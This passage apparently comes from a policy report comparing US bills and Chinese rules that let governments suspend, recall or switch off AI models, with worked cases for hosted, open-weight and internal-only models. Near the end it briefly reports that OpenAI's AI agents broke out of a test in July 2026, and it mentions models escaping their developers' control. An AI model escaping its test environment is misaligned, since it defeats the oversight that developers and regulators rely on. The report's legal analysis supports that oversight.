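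| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, deployment and internal use of frontier models | Provisional orders lapse after about 45 days; final orders last up to 90 days and are renewable | Sent to House committees in July |
| Senate draft | The federal government; agency not reported | A finding that a model is unsafe | Release of certain highly advanced models | Challenge in federal court | No public text in mid-September |
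| Amodei's proposal | The federal government | Unacceptable risk to the public | Releases, internal training and internal use at frontier companies | A "well-defined administrative process" | An essay, not a bill |

The House plans from November mostly concern the states. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing certain new duties on AI developers. On 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would also set a federal minimum.

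Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects vetoes from President Trump and thinks a bipartisan majority large enough to override one is unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans may be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety.

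### The case against such a power

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's plan met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Anthropic can afford mandatory tests, resident inspectors and waiting periods, but these might put a newcomer close to the frontier out of business. An official who relies on the leading companies for expertise may also come to see their rivals as the main danger.

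This is a real risk, and the size thresholds in the bills only partly address it, because a small firm loses their protection just as it starts to compete seriously. On the other hand, Anthropic is the company whose models the US government has taken offline. Sacks also defended the June order, so he can hardly object in principle to the government switching off a model. He might say that rare emergencies call for one-off decisions and that a permanent licensing office would be worse, but favouritism is hardest to detect in one-off decisions.

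Officials could abuse a blocking power no matter which companies had helped write it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the June order a significant escalation in "the politicization of AI". A statute could make such orders more common by making them easier to defend in court. But it could also require officials to provide detailed reasons and written evidence. Anthropic says it had received neither when it shut the models down. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set such standards if Washington is going to treat models as assets it can switch on and off. That seems right if the realistic alternative is more letters like the one in June, but less so if a court would have struck that letter down.

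Shutting down a model can also make people less safe. Some allied governments were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems when the order cut them off. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". Anthropic said that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, companies would essentially have to stop releasing new models, because no company can yet prevent every jailbreak. A high threshold for action, like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, would address that objection, but it may also prevent the government from acting until the harm is done.

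### US law in the three cases

In case A, a hosted model, the June order showed that a US agency can get a model switched off worldwide within hours. The legal basis was doubtful, and the result depended on a gap in Anthropic's records. Because export law restricts what foreigners receive, a company that could verify nationality might comply and still serve every American, including any planning a cyberattack. Commerce would have no obvious way to stop the company from doing so.

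Export law is much weaker in case B, where people have already downloaded an open-weight model. The exemption for widely disseminated software fits better here than it did for Fable 5, and an order to the developer would not affect existing copies. Commerce would have a stronger argument before release, when the weights are still private and publishing them would send them abroad. As drafted, the AI Kill Switch Act would do little in case B, because it covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar. It might apply to a large cloud company that runs someone else's open-weight model, but not to a developer that only posts the files.

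The deemed-export rule has its strongest legal basis in case C, where only the developer uses the model. Employees who handle the weights have access to the technology itself, so Commerce could require a licence for those who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein warns that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Other staff could keep running the model, and no federal agency has clear power to stop them. Of the two House bills, only the FRONTIER Act would expressly provide that power.

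## China's power to suspend generative AI services

Chinese regulators have had a specific power to suspend generative AI services since 15 August 2023, when the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued the Measures jointly with six other government bodies. None of the Measures' 24 articles provides for the withdrawal or recall of a model.

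### Who the Measures cover

Article 2 applies the Measures to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. The official Chinese text exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering the public a service. A bank that gives a chatbot only to its own staff is therefore exempt, although data-protection law still applies to it.

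The Chinese definition of a provider is broader than the EU's, which centres on the company that develops a model. Under Article 22, a provider is any organisation or individual that uses generative AI to offer generative AI services, including through an API. Both a developer that sells API access and a start-up that builds an app on that API can be providers. One model may therefore be used in dozens of services, each with its own legally responsible provider.

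### Duties before and after launch

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing, which registers the algorithm with the authorities, for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". A chatbot open to everyone would probably fit that description, but a tool that removes noise from recordings might not. Feng's *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* describes these duties more broadly than the text does, as applying to all AI services.

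Article 17 doesn't expressly require the two steps before launch, but in practice the authorities treat them as a condition of launching. Press reports describe products as "approved". By mid-2024 companies had registered 117 generative AI products with the CAC, according to Tech Edition's *China cracks down on unauthorised ChatGPT access on the mainland*. The CAC announced another 73 filings in the last two months of 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025).

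Article 14 gives the provider the first responsibility for policing a running service. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the fault through measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. If a user is using the service to break the law, the provider must warn that user, limit functions or cut off access, and keep records. The retraining duty is the closest the Measures come to a remedy that acts on the model itself.

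Officials can also inspect generative AI services. Article 19 obliges a provider to explain the source and scale of its training data, how it labelled the data and how its algorithms work, and to give "necessary technical, data, and other supports and assistance". AGORA's English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), mistranslates the Chinese word for "scale" (规模) as "models". The article does not mention access to a model's weights, which the EU's evaluators can expressly demand, but Chinese officials might still get access through the general duty to assist.

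### How Article 21 leads to a suspension

Under Article 21, officials must first apply any penalty set by other legislation, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. If those laws set no penalty for what the provider did, officials can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the fault by a deadline. They can order a suspension only if the provider refuses to correct the fault or "the circumstances are serious". In serious cases, they do not have to order a correction first.

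The article sets no maximum length for a suspension and doesn't define "serious". It also doesn't specify how a suspension ends, though the earlier steps imply that the service can resume once the provider has fixed the problem.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's April 2023 draft included fines and the termination of services, but the final version dropped both, according to PwC China's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), an analysis of the new rules. Officials who want to impose a fine or a permanent closure now have to rely on another law.

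This ordering lets companies argue that, on a literal reading, officials cannot add a suspension under the Measures when the Cybersecurity Law already punishes the breach with a fine. Officials would have a stronger case if they relied on a duty that exists only in the AI rules, such as the duty to carry out a security assessment.

### Services from abroad

A Chinese regulator can't easily discipline a company with no presence in China, so Article 20 targets access to its service from China. When a service supplied from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the CAC must notify "relevant organs" to take technical and other necessary measures against it. The article doesn't specify the measures, but the Cybersecurity Law uses almost the same words about foreign content, where the stated purpose is to block its spread.

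*The "Hidden Reefs" of Data Compliance* (2026), a guide from Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, claims that the Measures do not bind overseas providers. This seems inconsistent with Article 20, which holds foreign services to the same rules, although the article contains no penalty for the foreign company.

Intermediaries inside China are easier to reach. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. The store told developers they lacked licences required under China's earlier rules on synthetic content, according to the law firm Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). OpenAI itself began blocking API access from mainland China in July 2024.

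### What the Cybersecurity Law adds

The Cybersecurity Law contains much heavier sanctions than the Measures. Lawmakers amended it in October 2025 for the first time since it came into force in 2017, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026).

Its Article 69 punishes network operators that fail to stop, delete, record or report prohibited content. If an operator refuses to correct the problem, or if the case is serious, officials can suspend its business, close its website or app, or revoke a permit or its operating licence. If the consequences are "exceptionally severe", officials must impose one of these orders and a fine of up to RMB 10 million, or about $1.5 million. The law firm HSF Kramer points out that the amendment made closure orders apply to apps as they do to websites.

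This article fits AI output imperfectly because one of the duties it enforces concerns information that an operator's users publish, whereas a chatbot's answer comes from the operator's own software. Officials can avoid this problem by identifying the content themselves and ordering the operator to stop transmitting it. Disobeying that order is a separate ground for punishment.

Security failures lead to different penalties. The table draws on *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

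| What the operator failed to do | Highest fine on the company | Suspension or closure? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or remove prohibited content (Article 69) | RMB 10 million | Yes |
| Check users' real identities where the law requires it (Article 64) | RMB 500,000 | Yes |
| Protect its network or respond to security incidents (Article 61) | RMB 10 million | No |
| Promptly fix a security flaw in its product or service (Article 62) | RMB 10 million | No |

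Under the Cybersecurity Law, a chatbot operator that keeps letting banned political content through can lose its app and its licence, while one that leaves a dangerous security flaw unfixed faces only fines and a correction order. The law is therefore a weaker tool against a model that is good at hacking than against one that produces banned content, though other laws may fill some of this gap.

The amendment also added an article on AI, which commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. None of the law's penalty provisions refer to this article, so on its own it gives officials no new power to shut down services.

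China also issued rules in 2026 for AI that imitates a human personality, according to Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). Han Kun's commentary on the December 2025 draft explains that it covered products that interact emotionally with the public in mainland China. Like the Interim Measures, the draft focused on the service rather than the underlying model. As of May 2026, China still had no general AI statute, which might have included a recall power.

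### Enforcement cases

Little information about suspensions is public. Officials often publish totals or brief notices, and accounts of individual cases tend to omit the company's name or how long the order lasted.

The clearest example comes from Shanghai. In June 2025, Barbara Li, a lawyer at Reed Smith, reported in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that the city's branch of the CAC had found several generative AI platforms operating without the required security assessments. The platforms had produced pornographic and violent content, among other things. Li wrote that some companies had to make comprehensive corrections and that their services were offline "pending review". Li does not name the companies or give dates for the services' return.

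In 2024 the CAC's branch in Chongqing, in south-western China, summoned Rongcheng Network Technology Studio, which ran more than ten websites and had offered access to ChatGPT without a security assessment. Officials ordered the studio to disable that access immediately, but the order did not affect OpenAI's model itself. Feng mentions no end date, and the studio would presumably have needed an assessment before restoring access.

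MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* (2024) reports that Chongqing regulators penalised four AI providers in the first half of that year, three for offering services illegally and one over illegal content. Tech Edition names an AI writing site, Yizigpt.com, among several operators that had failed to filter illegal output. It lists the group's punishments as fines, business shutdowns and detention but does not specify which one the site received, so the case cannot be counted as a documented suspension.

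Officials sometimes stop at the milder steps. In December 2025, they found that an AI chat platform in Chongqing's Rongchang district had no proper content-moderation system and had generated prohibited material. They ordered the operator to fix this by a deadline and formally warned the staff responsible, according to MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025). The case summary mentions no suspension.

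National campaigns produce much larger numbers. CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) reports that regulators dealt with more than 3,500 such products between April and June 2025. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that Shanghai alone took down about 2,700 AI agents in a campaign whose targets included one-click "undressing" tools and unauthorised voice cloning. These totals include many small applications, so they are a poor guide to how often officials suspend a service that runs on a leading general-purpose model.

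In April 2026 the CAC told local regulators to act against the well-known apps CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI for failing to label AI-generated content, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026).

### How suspension differs from recall

Legally, a suspension applies to a service, usually until the provider corrects a fault, while a recall applies to the model. To someone using a hosted chatbot, the two feel the same because the service stops working. After a suspension, however, the same model can keep running in another company's app, and the suspended company may be able to return with a different model.

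Chinese regulators can suspend a generative AI service because it produced unlawful content or because its provider skipped an assessment, even if nobody thinks the model is dangerous. By contrast, a recall under Article 93 of the EU AI Act would be hard to justify over a missed procedural requirement alone.

Suspending a service is often better targeted than removing the underlying model. If an app's own instructions cause the harmful output, removing the model would also disrupt every other business that relies on it. But if the model itself is the cause, officials have to find each service that uses it or persuade the developer to cut off its API customers.

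### Does screening before launch make recall less necessary?

China's filing requirement plausibly makes it easier to deal with dangerous AI services. A regulator that examines services before the public can use them should have fewer dangerous ones to remove later. Filing also gives officials a record of who runs each service, so they know whom to contact in an emergency. And a company that needs the regulator's cooperation for its next product has a strong reason to obey an informal request about its current one.

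But the screening mainly addresses content. Article 17 applies to services that could influence or mobilise the public, and sets no threshold for computing power or dangerous abilities. Article 4's list of banned output begins with material that incites subversion or undermines the socialist system. *A Red Flag*, a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, attributes China's approach to generative AI largely to political caution. An official question-and-answer document on the Measures lists false information, violations of personal data rights, data security and bias as the problems that prompted them. It does not mention models that can break into computers or escape their developers' control.

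Content control and safety overlap somewhat. The Measures ban output that promotes terrorism or endangers national security, and a filter built for that purpose might also block requests for help planning an attack. *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, sets out technical requirements for companies. Still, checking what a chatbot will say is a weak test of what an AI agent can do with access to a computer. Even a better test would miss a jailbreak discovered a month after launch, when a recall power would be useful.

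### Chinese law in the three cases

Chinese law works well for a hosted model (case A) if the company is in China. Officials can suspend its public chatbot. They also have a basis for suspending access through other companies' products, because the definition of a provider includes API suppliers. For serious content violations, they can also close the app or revoke the operating licence. The Measures protect only the public in mainland China, so a suspension under them might not stop the company from serving customers abroad. Losing its licence would damage the whole business far more. If the company is foreign, officials can block the service and punish local resellers, but the model stays online elsewhere.

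In case B, where people have downloaded an open-weight model, officials could use the Measures mainly against public services that run a copy. Article 7 requires providers to use foundation models from "lawful sources". If officials declared a model unlawful, they could argue that every public service built on it had to switch to another, though this would stretch the clause, which concerns where models come from. A developer that only posts the weights may not be a provider, because weights generate nothing until someone runs them.

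Officials could try to make a Chinese repository delete a model's weights, because the Cybersecurity Law lets them order any network operator to remove prohibited information. They would have to show that the weights themselves are prohibited information, not just a tool that can produce it. The Measures contain no procedure for retrieving copies, and they exempt companies and universities that use a copy internally.

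Under the same exemption, the Measures do not cover case C, a model that only its developer uses. The Cybersecurity Law has no such exemption. It defines a network broadly enough to include a company's own computers, and a network operator as whoever owns or manages a network. If an incident like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test, happened in China, officials could require the developer to take whatever technical measures were necessary to contain the harm, which could plausibly include switching the model off.

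Provincial authorities can also summon a company's head before any incident if the company's network poses "relatively significant security risks". The company must then make the changes the authorities require. But officials would have to know about the risk, and the Measures do not require a developer to file a model that it has never offered to the public.
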